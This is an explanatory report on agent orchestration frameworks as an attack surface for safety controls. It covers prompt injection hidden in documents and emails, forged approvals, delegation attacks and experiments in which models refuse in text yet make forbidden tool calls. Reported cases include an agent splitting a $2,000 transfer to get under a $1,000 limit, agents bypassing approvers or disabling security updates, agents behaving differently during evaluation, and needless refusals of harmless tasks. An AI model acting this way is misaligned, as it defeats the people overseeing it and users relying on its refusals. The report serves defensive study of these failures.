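# Agent orchestration frameworks as an attack surface for AI safety controls

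## How agent frameworks work and where safety controls sit

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling software tools, such as a file reader or an email client, and using each result to choose the next step. The model only produces text, so other software has to send it the task, read its reply, run the tool it named, return the result and decide when to stop. An agent orchestration framework is a library that does this work, so developers don't have to write the code again for every agent. Most frameworks can also provide memory, connect several agents and pause for a human decision.

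A safety control is anything meant to prevent, stop or record a harmful action, such as a refusal trained into the model, a permission check, a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) or a log. Some controls are built into the model. Many of the others have to act after the model has chosen an action and before the action takes effect, which is where the framework operates. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) puts runtime checks at the point where the orchestrating software dispatches tool calls, because a check there can inspect an action before it affects anything outside. This position also makes the framework part of the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can get something into the system.

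### The loop and the products built on it

OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide for developers, describes the basic loop. The software calls the model with the prepared input and inspects the output. If the output contains tool calls, the software executes them and repeats the loop. If the model has handed the work to another agent, the software switches to that agent and repeats the loop. If there is a final answer and no tool work left, it returns the answer. A tool call is a structured request, usually a tool's name and some arguments, that the model writes and ordinary code carries out.

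The best-known frameworks differ mainly in how much they leave for the developer to decide. LangChain, a company whose main framework has the same name, calls everything around the model a "harness": the prompt, the tools, and the middleware, which is code that runs at set points in the agent's loop. LangChain builds its agents on its lower-level framework, LangGraph, which lets a developer lay out the work as a graph of steps that share one saved state. The developer can mix fixed steps with steps that the model directs. Microsoft presents Agent Framework as the direct successor to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. InfoQ (2025), covering the preview release, described AutoGen as the experimental multi-agent project and Semantic Kernel as the one built for enterprise use. CrewAI divides its framework into "flows", which hold the state and decide the order of work, and "crews", which are teams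 of agents that receive tasks from a flow.

The OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit) runs the agent loop inside the developer's application. OpenAI recommends it where the developer's server manages the tools, stored state and approval decisions. OpenAI also sells a managed alternative in which it runs the harness and saves the session, so who is responsible for a control can depend on which product the customer picks.

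A scaffold is the arrangement of prompts, calls and steps around a model in one application. It is narrower than a framework, so two applications built on the same framework, such as LangGraph, can have quite different scaffolds.

### One request, followed through six layers

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a quarterly report and email the summary to the finance team. The agent has one tool that reads files and another that sends email. Four parties can add safety controls to this agent. The model developer trains the model, the framework maintainer publishes the library, the application developer builds the agent, and the operator runs it with real accounts and data. One company may fill several of these roles.

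| Layer | What happens in the example | Controls that can act there | Who supplies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model reads the request and the report and writes a summary | Trained refusals, training against prompt injection | Model developer |
| Tool selection | The model requests the email tool and names a recipient | A short tool list, guardrails, an approval gate | Framework maintainer (mechanism), application developer (rules) |
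| Tool execution | Code opens the file and, later, sends the email | Argument checks, narrow credentials, a sandbox | Application developer, operator |
| Saved state | The unfinished run waits in storage | Access control, encryption, safe loading | Framework maintainer, application developer, operator |
| Other agents | A summarising agent passes text to a mailing agent | Verified identities, fresh permission checks | Application developer, operator |
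| Installed packages | Outside code parses the report and talks to the mail server | Source checks, approved versions, component lists | Package publisher, framework maintainer, application developer, operator |

Trust boundaries separate most of these layers. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta et al., 2026) defines a trust boundary as a point where data, instructions or requests pass between components with different privileges or trust assumptions, so the receiving component has to assess them itself. The paper covers seven: user to model, outside content to model, model to tool, and agent to file system, execution environment, memory and other agents. At each one, it examines who is making the request, whether that identity has been verified, what the requester may do, and whether the request's origin is still visible after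 it has passed through several components.

**The model.** The framework assembles the model's input from several pieces and labels each with a role. Microsoft tells developers to trust only the "system" role, which carries the developer's own instructions, and to treat user messages, tool results and even the model's earlier replies as untrusted. The labels help, but the model still receives everything as text. This leaves room for prompt injection, where the model wrongly treats text from a user or a document as an instruction it should follow. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent searching an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward recent messages to a stranger. In the running example, the equivalent would be a sentence buried in the quarterly report. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text, monitors traffic for attacks and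 hires outside testers, but tells customers that these safeguards are no guarantee.

**Tool selection.** The simplest control is to leave out tools the task doesn't need. In one experiment, Lazer and colleagues ask an agent to summarise a project status report, a task close to the running example, and give it an extra tool that reads a secret file. The agent never needs that tool for the summary, so every use of it is a failure that leaving it out would have prevented.

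For the tools that remain, the developer can add guardrails, which automatically check inputs, outputs or tool calls, and approval gates, which hold an action until a person accepts or rejects it. LangChain puts such checks in code because some policies have to hold whatever the model does, and a prompt cannot ensure that. However, these checks don't suit every policy. In Koch's example of a procurement agent, "purchases above €5,000 need human approval" makes a good runtime rule because it is crisp and the software can see the amount beforehand, while "supplier ranking should remain fair" makes a poor one and belongs in design review and audit. For the emailing agent, software can likewise check at runtime that recipients appear in the company directory, but a rule that the summary must not mislead belongs in design review and audit.

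In Microsoft's framework, all tools run without user approval unless the developer requires it. Microsoft lists sending email among the irreversible operations that carry higher risk. Yet an application developer who installs the framework, connects a mailbox and changes nothing else has an agent that sends email without anyone approving it.

**Tool execution.** Once the call goes through, ordinary code runs with whatever rights the application holds. If the mailbox credential can read every inbox in the company, so can any request that reaches the tool. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation before anything executes it. Microsoft similarly advises developers to treat the arguments a model supplies as untrusted user input and check them against known good values. In the example, that means confirming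 that the file is in the reports folder and that the address is one the company uses. The operator can limit the damage further with narrow credentials and a sandbox, but Lazer and colleagues report that LangChain, for example, does not require a sandbox.

**Saved state.** If the developer added an approval gate, the run may wait overnight for approval. The framework saves a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state from which the run can resume. OpenAI describes approvals as paused runs that later continue from the same state. Resuming involves deserialisation, which turns stored data back into live program objects. Microsoft warns that restoring a session from an untrusted source amounts to accepting untrusted input, and that someone who has tampered with the storage could change the roles on saved messages to give them more authority. A line from the report could then be labelled as a developer's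 instruction when the run resumes.

**Other agents.** The developer might have one agent summarise documents and another send email. This can improve security because the agent that reads untrusted documents holds no mailbox credential. This protection fails if the mailing agent does whatever the summarising agent asks. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a party with few privileges gets a more privileged one to act for it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and authenticating every call between agents. Frameworks give agents names and session numbers, but Lazer and colleagues point out that these identifiers do not prove who sent a message.

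**Installed packages.** Developers usually get a framework from a package registry, a public store of software components such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. OpenAI distributes its Agents SDK for Python through PyPI. A package normally needs other packages, which may need others in turn, and the whole set is called the dependency tree. The developer of the emailing agent may pick four or five packages by name, and the installer fetches the rest. Some agents also connect to MCP servers, which offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to verify where components come from, keep a registry of trusted ones and restrict agents to approved tools and versions. It also warns that some tools and agents load new packages while they run, which checks at installation would miss.

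Lazer and colleagues do not include packages among their seven boundaries. It makes sense to treat packages separately because their code runs inside the application, with the same rights, and does not normally send it requests across a boundary.

A disclosed flaw in a particular piece of software usually receives a CVE, a public identifier for the vulnerability. A CVSS score, from 0 to 10, rates its severity. Both are useful for tracking patches, but they cover only part of the problem. For example, an agent that sends email without approval because its developer kept a documented default will normally have no CVE, since the software is working as its maintainer intended.

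The application developer is responsible for many of the controls in the table, and the framework maintainers say so openly. Microsoft describes security as a shared responsibility in which it provides building blocks, and its framework sets no limits on input length, output length or request rates. LangChain's standard agent stops by default only after 9,999 steps, and LangChain advises a lower limit for production. There is a reasonable case for this division, because a library's maintainer cannot know which recipients or amounts are reasonable in another company. The drawback is that many controls depend on a developer who may have little security training. Dehghantanha's threat model assumes a developer who is well-intentioned but "not fully security-savvy".

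### Attackers, and models that misbehave without one

The attacker can be a user who tries to talk the agent into doing something the user could not do directly. The attacker can also be someone who wrote or edited a document the agent reads, such as the quarterly report in the running example, and who may never touch the system. A network attacker can reach a server that the operator left exposed or, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre describes, read, alter or replay messages between components. A package publisher can attack earlier, by getting hostile code into something the developer installs. Dehghantanha adds insiders, who can change prompts or switch off logging, and outside services that an attacker has taken over, such as the mail provider.

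A model can also do harm with no attacker present. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes attacks on models and deliberately planted backdoors from uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective or follow the letter of an instruction against its purpose. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require restarts. Similarly, an emailing agent told to get the summary out by noon might bypass a slow approver if it had a second route to the mail server.

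The two problems call for overlapping but not identical controls. An approval gate on outgoing email can stop a message whether a hidden instruction or the model's own shortcut produced it. Checking a package's origin does not protect against a misbehaving model. Trained refusals are also a weak protection, because they rely on the model that is at fault. Testing is harder too, because agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre.

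### Three ways to lose a control

A control is *weakened* when it still runs but stops less than it used to. Trained refusals are the main candidate for this. A model developer may have measured them in plain conversation, but inside a scaffold the same harmful request can arrive as one small subtask among many, surrounded by tool output. Finding out whether refusals actually weaken there takes repeated trials with and without the scaffold.

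A control can be *unenforced*, meaning that people assume it applies but no code applies it. Lazer and colleagues stress that a framework may support tool restrictions or approvals without anything enforcing them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that checks permissions once, at start-up, and then reuses the result. When an attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent has a permission system but can still call account-management functions that should have needed a new check each time. Gaps like this are often easy to find, since one well-chosen test or a careful reading of the configuration may be enough.

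Compromised code can also bypass a control. If the emailing agent's mail library is hostile, it can send messages without any tool call, so the guardrail never runs and the approver never sees a request, even if the model behaves correctly. Controls inside the application are then of little use, because the hostile code has the same permissions they do. Controls outside it can still work, such as a sandbox, a narrow mailbox credential, a network rule, or logs that the agent cannot write to, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends. An auditor who relies on the application's own records may find nothing wrong.

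## Whether a model's refusals survive inside a framework

A framework puts a model in different conditions from those in which it learned to refuse. It gives the model tools, so the model can act on a harmful request, and it may split the work into steps. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models often made tool calls that served requests they would have refused in chat. Splitting the work into steps raised some safety scores, lowered others and left many about the same.

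### Refused in chat, carried out with tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law and tested five open-weight models on them. Each request came in three matched forms: a plain chat message, a message to a model with tools, and a message that pressured a model with tools to comply. Half of the requests were harmful. The researchers used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected health data or left out a required approval number.

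A plain count of unsafe calls would mix up how often a model refuses in general with how often its refusals fail to carry over. Gupta and colleagues therefore looked only at the requests a model had refused in chat, and called their measure conditioned divergence:

*conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests refused in chat*

Qwen3-14B, for example, received 384 harmful requests in all three forms and refused about 289 of them in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 52%. The other four models ranged from 10% to 29%. The last column below is calculated from the paper's published rates and does not appear in the paper itself.

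| Model | Refused in chat, of 384 | Unsafe with tools, among requests refused in chat | Unsafe with tools, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 289 | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 167 | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 292 | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 243 | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 256 | 10% | 14% |

Every model was less likely to make an unsafe tool call on a request it had refused in chat, so a chat refusal has some predictive value. The difference is large for Llama, but so small for Qwen that a chat refusal is little help to a developer in predicting what the model will do with tools.

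Command R's 10% is less reassuring than it looks. The model called a tool on 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools on 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so it seems to have been less likely to use tools in general.

Pressure worsened the results of only two of the five models, raising Qwen's figure from 52% to 66% and Mistral's from 29% to 35%. The other three stayed level or improved slightly. All five models did better with a system prompt that contained explicit safety rules than with a neutral one. Gemma's divergence fell from 25% to 3%, while Qwen's fell from 63% to 39%, which is still high.

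The set-up had no planning module, memory or orchestration layer, so none of those can explain the gap. It nearly isolates the effect of tool access, but the prompts for models with tools named particular tools and the chat prompts did not, so some of the gap may come from that wording. The experiment also scored the tool calls without running them.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B on identical requests with and without a transfer tool, for 1,500 runs in total. The models worked with a simulated bank ledger whose rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get under that limit. The requests were ordinary business, not attacks. Some were plain, and others called the payment an internal adjustment, required some arithmetic, claimed special authority or described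 an emergency.

Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy. With it, Llama attempted or completed a forbidden transfer on 63% of the plain requests, 85% of the "internal adjustment" requests and 12% of the emergencies. Mistral followed the policy on every plain request but broke it on 76% of the internal adjustments. In one example, the model declined in chat to move $2,000 because of the limit, but with the tool it sent two transfers of $1,000, which a check on the size of each transfer would have let through.

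The experiment's design produces part of this contrast, though. A model with no transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the chat runs could only record bad advice. Mistral's chat answers also broke the policy on 18% of the arithmetic requests and 18% of the emergencies, although the abstract describes them as perfect. The experiment does show that a model can state a rule correctly and then break it when it acts.

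Yu and colleagues also infer from Llama's responses to arithmetic requests that guardrails hide a model's bad intentions. Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs where the sandbox blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of runs where the sandbox allowed them. Their conclusion doesn't follow from this gap, because the lower figure comes from the runs in which the sandbox blocked nothing.

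*Mind the GAP* (2026), a benchmark covering six frontier models and six regulated fields, provides better evidence for the general idea. Runtime controls reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. An evaluator who counts only completed harm would miss those attempts.

### Refusing and acting in the same reply

A model can refuse a request in its text and still make the forbidden tool call. In one transcript that Gupta and colleagues published, a user asks Gemma to pull a patient's record quietly, without an access request. Gemma answers that it cannot do this and cites privacy law, but the same reply contains a tool call that retrieves the record, including protected health information.

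The *Mind the GAP* experiments found 219 such cases even under system prompts that stressed safety, and all six models produced some. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that seven open-weight models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of their harmful tool calls. The agent loop runs the call regardless of the surrounding text, so a user who reads "I cannot do that", or an evaluator who grades only the text, may wrongly believe the model did not act.

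Nawal and colleagues gave each model a fixed web address and a tool to fetch the page, then asked it either to use the page for something harmful or to summarise it. Depending on the model, they called the tool for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests and 95% to 100% of the harmless ones, so they did respond to the difference. Replacing the harmful action in a request with a neutral one changed the call rate by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. Safety warnings in the system prompt, the tool description or both cut harmful calls by about 14 points on average, but even with both warnings the models called the tool for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

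Mistral 7B had the lowest rate of harmful tool calls, at 8%, but 67% of its responses overall were harmful. When it made no call, it often answered the harmful question from its training data. A low rate of tool calls therefore does not imply a high rate of refusals, which was also a problem with Command R's score.

One likely reason refusals fail to carry over is that training taught the model to produce a certain kind of text, and choosing a tool call is a somewhat different decision. Earlier research found a "refusal direction" in chat models, a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when the model refuses. Gupta and colleagues found that this signal weakened in four of their five models when tools were present, and that a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call in all five. However, restoring the signal to its chat level reversed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models,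 but 90% in Gemma, which had few to begin with. In most of these reversals, the model stopped calling tools rather than making a safer call.

When Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, harmful tool calls also fell in the three cases where the model kept using tools normally for harmless work, though some remained. Refusing in text and refusing to act seem to be related, so better chat training should help agents somewhat, but developers can't rely on it to prevent harmful tool calls.

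Most of these results come from fairly small open-weight models. Among commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 80.7% of harmful requests in ordinary form and 69.9% when they were phrased as tool operations, according to *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, which covers 1,040 matched pairs of prompts.

### What extra steps do to safety scores

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, reached a result that looks like the opposite. He tested six models in their February 2026 versions, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and collected 60,112 scored answers. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

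- In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls.
- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first copy may revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate "worker" calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the answers.

The questions came from existing benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusals.

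The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, and 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold. Both differences from direct questioning were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for practical equivalence. With map-reduce, the rate fell 7.3 points to 68.6%, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Much of that drop seems to come from how map-reduce handled the questions. The bias, truthfulness and sycophancy benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the model usually left out the answer options when it split up a question. In a sample of recorded runs, 75 of 150 original questions contained options, but only 8 of the 423 worker calls did. Without the options, the workers answered as if the question were open-ended, and the final call had to match their answers to options they had not been given.

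To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt for 200 bias and truthfulness questions. Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186. The change recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of Llama 4 Maverick's smaller loss. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, so the missing options may not be the full explanation.

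The drop could still cause harm in practice, because a pipeline that loses answer options could presumably also lose a condition or a warning from a real request. But it doesn't show that map-reduce undid the models' safety training.

The format of a question affects safety scores even when no scaffold splits the question up. In a separate experiment, Gringras put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Moving to open-ended questions raised the sycophancy benchmark's score for resisting the user's view from 34% to 53%, the bias score from 94% to 99% and the truthfulness score from 79% to 85%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 85% to 76%. The models may have resisted the user's view more often because open-ended questions don't show them the flattering answer, so they would have to come up with it themselves.

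Software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key, and another model graded the open-ended ones, so these gaps include differences in grading. The choice of test, including how it is graded, can move a safety score by 5 to 20 points, so small differences between scaffolds are weak evidence that one is safer than another.

### Why models moved in opposite directions

The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's rate of resisting the user's view fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

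Part of the explanation may be what each model passed on to its workers. The sycophancy questions include a description of the user, often with political views. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions about half the time, and Llama 4 about a quarter of the time. Across all the models, resistance to sycophancy was 25% when these details appeared in the sub-questions and 40% when they did not. A worker can't tailor its answer to an opinion it doesn't receive. Llama 4's resistance was also so low to begin with that it had little room to fall. Gringras did this analysis after seeing the results, and it shows only a correlation, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

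The average score on the refusal benchmark improved by 8.4 points under map-reduce, but this average is misleading. Three quarters of the prompts are harmless ones that an overcautious model may refuse, so the average can improve even when a model refuses fewer unsafe requests. GPT-5.2's rate of needless refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, while Llama 4 refused 94.4% of unsafe prompts when asked directly and 83.2% under map-reduce.

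Gringras also ran small tests on real frameworks, with 50 questions for each set-up. On the bias benchmark, a LangChain pipeline whose steps told the model to look for bias scored 24 points lower than one that passed the question along. A LangChain map-reduce pipeline whose workers saw the original question lost only 4 points, while Gringras's own map-reduce pipeline lost 28 on the same questions with the same model. These samples are too small for a ranking, but they suggest that the prompts and the information passed between steps matter more than which library the developer uses.

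A larger test on six models supports the point about prompts. Gringras fixed the number of calls at four and changed only the instructions. Mild instructions moved bias scores by less than 4 points in every model, while aggressive instructions to check for bias lowered them by 2 to 22 points. Much of this loss came from overcaution, as the models more often answered that a question could not be settled when the passage did settle it.

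The main experiment has two limits. Opus 4.6 was both one of the models tested and the main model used to build the test software, although the map-reduce loss is still 5.6 points with Opus 4.6 excluded. More importantly, the scaffolds gave the models almost no way to do anything dangerous. The only tools were a calculator, a text search over the prompt and a scratchpad, and the model used one in about a quarter of the ReAct runs. A benchmark like this can show whether answers change, but not whether an agent would take a dangerous action such as sending money.

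### AutoGen and CrewAI under attack

A model might refuse more often in one framework than in another because the frameworks pass requests along differently. In *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, Nguyen and Husain (2025) built the same seven-agent university information system in AutoGen and in CrewAI. They tried 13 attacks on each version with five models, 130 cases in total. The AutoGen system rejected 34 of 65 attacks (52.3%) and the CrewAI system rejected 20 of 65 (30.8%).

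With samples this small, the uncertainty is wide. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.523 × 0.477 / 65 + 0.308 × 0.692 / 65) ≈ 0.084,

so the 95% interval around the 21.5-point difference runs from about 5 to 38 points. Even that is too simple, because it treats the 65 cases as independent. Really there were 13 prompts, which Nguyen and Husain reused for every model, and a prompt that works on one model may well work on another.

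When the cases are matched one by one, the two frameworks had the same outcome in 51 of the 65 pairs. In all 14 others, the attack succeeded on CrewAI and failed on AutoGen. Six of those 14 came from Grok 2. Without that model, the rejection rates are 50% on AutoGen and 35% on CrewAI. All five models rejected fewer attacks on CrewAI, which would happen by chance about one time in 32 if each model were equally likely to do better on either framework. The direction of the difference therefore looks more reliable than its size.

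Nguyen and Husain suggest that AutoGen did better because an agent receives the full conversation when it takes over, while CrewAI's orchestrator may summarise or rewrite a request before handing it on. A specialist agent might miss the signs of an attack as a result. This explanation would fit Gringras's finding about lost answer options, but Nguyen and Husain did not test it. A proper test would keep the framework fixed and vary how much of the conversation each agent sees.

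These results are a weak basis for choosing a framework today. "Rejections" included cases where agents passed the task around without getting anywhere, which is a poor safety control. One of the 13 "attacks" was a legitimate request for student data. The models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are well behind current ones, and Microsoft has since replaced AutoGen with Agent Framework.

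### Scaffolds that make refusing easier

A scaffold can also add safety. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a system in which the agent plans, can check the plan for risks, and then acts or refuses. Refusing is a tool call that ends the run. This addresses the problem of a model that declines in words but acts anyway, because the refusal goes through the same channel as the action.

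They added this structure to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without retraining them. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for agents, the refusal rate rose from zero to 92% for GPT-4o and 91% for GPT-5. The original set-up had no refusal mechanism, so the harm scores are a fairer comparison. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.31 to 0.07 and GPT-5's from 0.11 to 0.06. GPT-5 improved less because it was already doing much less harm. The added structure also made GPT-4o refuse 19% of harmless tasks and GPT-5 refuse 24%.

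Agarwal and colleagues also trained three open-weight models to work this way, with mixed results. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score halved, from 0.18 to 0.09, while Qwen3-4B's hardly changed. Phi-4's harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09, but its refusal rate on harmless tasks fell from 43% to 19%, so the tradeoff may be reasonable.

A version of Qwen2.5-7B that had the refusal tool but no separate safety check refused 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the full system. It also did worse on the harmless tasks it accepted. This suggests that developers who want refusals to hold should give the agent both the tool and the safety check. Refusal still depends on the model, so this does not replace a check in ordinary code.

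### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments measured different things, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. Gupta and colleagues and Yu and colleagues tested whether a model with tools would take a forbidden action. Gringras mostly tested whether a model would choose the right answer to a question. Nguyen and Husain recorded whether an attack on a whole system had any success, and many of their attacks were only attempts to get information about the system itself. A ReAct loop could leave a model's multiple-choice answers almost unchanged, and the same model could still break a transfer limit when given a payment tool.

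In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) give a general argument for expecting such splits. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. An agent in that situation would have to work out what is happening from emails, files and chat messages, and it could choose among many actions instead of two or three listed ones. Predicting the agent's behaviour from the test answers requires assuming that they carry over to the model inside a scaffold, which the two call "scaffold-generalization". They concede that their case against this assumption is preliminary and that the question remains open.

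The tool experiments provide fairly strong evidence against the assumption as it applies to refusals, because several groups found the gap with different prompts, tools and models. Gringras's results are better evidence that extra steps do not reduce safety by a fixed amount, and that a developer has to test the particular combination of model and scaffold. They provide little evidence about dangerous tool calls, which his scaffolds could not make.

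It is unclear how large the gap is in the newest models. None of these experiments tested a model released in the second half of 2026. The most recent models tested were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and Gringras tested those on questions, not harmful actions. Newer models may well have had more training on refusing tool calls, and the smaller drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a hopeful sign. But the rates measured in Qwen3-14B or Llama 3.1 are not estimates for current systems, whose rates could be higher or lower.

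## Who authorises a tool call

A model that can state a rule may still make a call that breaks it, so other software has to decide whether the call goes ahead. That software has to check who made the request (identity), what the requester may do (authorisation) and where the instruction behind the request came from (origin). Suppose the emailing agent from the running example sends the mail server a request to email a stranger. The server can verify the agent's identity, and the agent's account has permission to send email. But the instruction came from a sentence that someone hid in the quarterly report, and the employee who set the task never asked for the email.

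*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's choice of tool as a proposal that other software has to approve. The usual credentials carry too little information for that decision. OAuth, a common standard for letting an application act for a user, describes permissions with labels such as "email.send". The label does not record which task the user had in mind, who may receive the email or when the task is over.

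### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem is named after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. When one user gave the compiler the name of the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the company's billing information.

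In Hardy's account, the code that produced the debugging file was correct when the programmers wrote it and became dangerous only when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. Telling the compiler to refuse the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

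Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the output file. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

An agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The emailing agent holds the company's mailbox credential and takes in text from whoever wrote the report. It may be harder to protect than the compiler, because a malicious request can arrive in the middle of a document, whereas the compiler received the user's file name as a separate input. Whether the agent acts on such a request depends on a model whose behaviour is hard to predict. Surapani and colleagues found no framework in the literature they reviewed that applies the capability approach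 all the way from the user to the tool.

A recent case looks similar. In *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, Muncaster (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a flaw in an AI tool had led to unauthorised access to Instagram accounts, after a failure to verify email addresses during password resets.

### What frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public source code of the frameworks LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit that connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are allowed. The software may check that an account number has the right format, but a stranger's account number would pass that check.

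In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain's normal code carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an unauthorised account. Mellafe Zuvic then put a checker called ScopeGate in front of the tools, which compares each call with the operator's lists and limits and refuses anything they do not cover. ScopeGate stopped the same call, 48 prepared attempts to bypass the checker, and 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could see why its earlier calls had failed. Because Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the checker and the tests, this is decent evidence that the approach works but weak evidence about how well it would withstand a determined outsider. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was not a valid number, so checks like this need careful testing.

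The audit covers defaults in public code. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe may run others on its servers. The risk from the missing check also depends on the model. In a companion benchmark by Mellafe Zuvic, twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models.

### Ten experiments on four frameworks

Lazer and colleagues attacked working agents in LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. All the agents used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. Ten of the twelve experiments concerned tools, files, commands and delegation, and the other two planted false information in the agents' memory. The researchers recorded attempts separately from effects, so an agent that only proposed a forbidden command did not count as compromised.

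| What the attacker wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Use of a secret-file tool, through the user's request or a document (two experiments) | One of four kinds of instruction worked on LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw; none worked on AutoGen. No final answer revealed the secret |
| A secret file, by combining available tools | All four allowed access |
| A private file, by changing where a path led after the agent had checked it | All four allowed access |
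| A file outside the assigned folder | All four blocked access |
| Unauthorised shell commands | No command ran |
| An unauthorised file, by passing an encoded instruction to a privileged component | Three created it; LangChain created one with the wrong name |
| A remote-control connection, by passing a command between agents | All four blocked the command |
| A protected file, by delegating the request to a more privileged agent | All four revealed it without an authorisation check, and none with one |
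| An unauthorised action, by forging a reviewer's approval | All four acted without verification, and none with it |

In the cases where all four frameworks allowed access, a permission that was valid for one purpose or at one moment was reused for another. For example, the agent had a file-reading tool for summarising a report, but nothing limited the tool to that report. The encoded instruction shows the same weakness between components. The component that decoded the text had no access to files, but it automatically passed its output to one that did.

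Checks made when the agent tried to act did better. To keep agents inside their folder, the researchers had three of the frameworks check where each path really led before opening it, and in OpenClaw they relied on a sandbox. In the shell experiment, LangChain's agent accepted the malicious commands, but an approval gate stopped them. The agents in the other three frameworks ignored the commands, so the experiment shows little about what would have happened if those agents had accepted them.

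The remote-control result is less reassuring than the table suggests. A planning agent passed the command to a more privileged agent without a check, and a filter then recognised it as dangerous. When the request was vaguer, the planner produced an ordinary remote-login command, which the simulated shell ran. The filter looked for a known kind of attack and did not check whether anyone had authorised the connection.

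Verification completely changed the outcome in the last two experiments. In the unprotected version of the delegation experiment, the receiving agent could read protected files and did so because another agent had passed on the request. The protected version checked whether the originating agent had the right to delegate, and removed the requested action and file path if that agent did not. It also withheld the file-reading tool from the receiving agent or replaced that agent with one that lacked the tool. Because the researchers made both changes together, we can't tell whether the check would have been enough on its own.

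In the forged-approval attack, the unprotected agents accepted a bare claim that a reviewer had agreed. In the protected version, the reviewer issued a structured record with the approved action, the file name and the request number, and a coordinator checked those details before anything ran.

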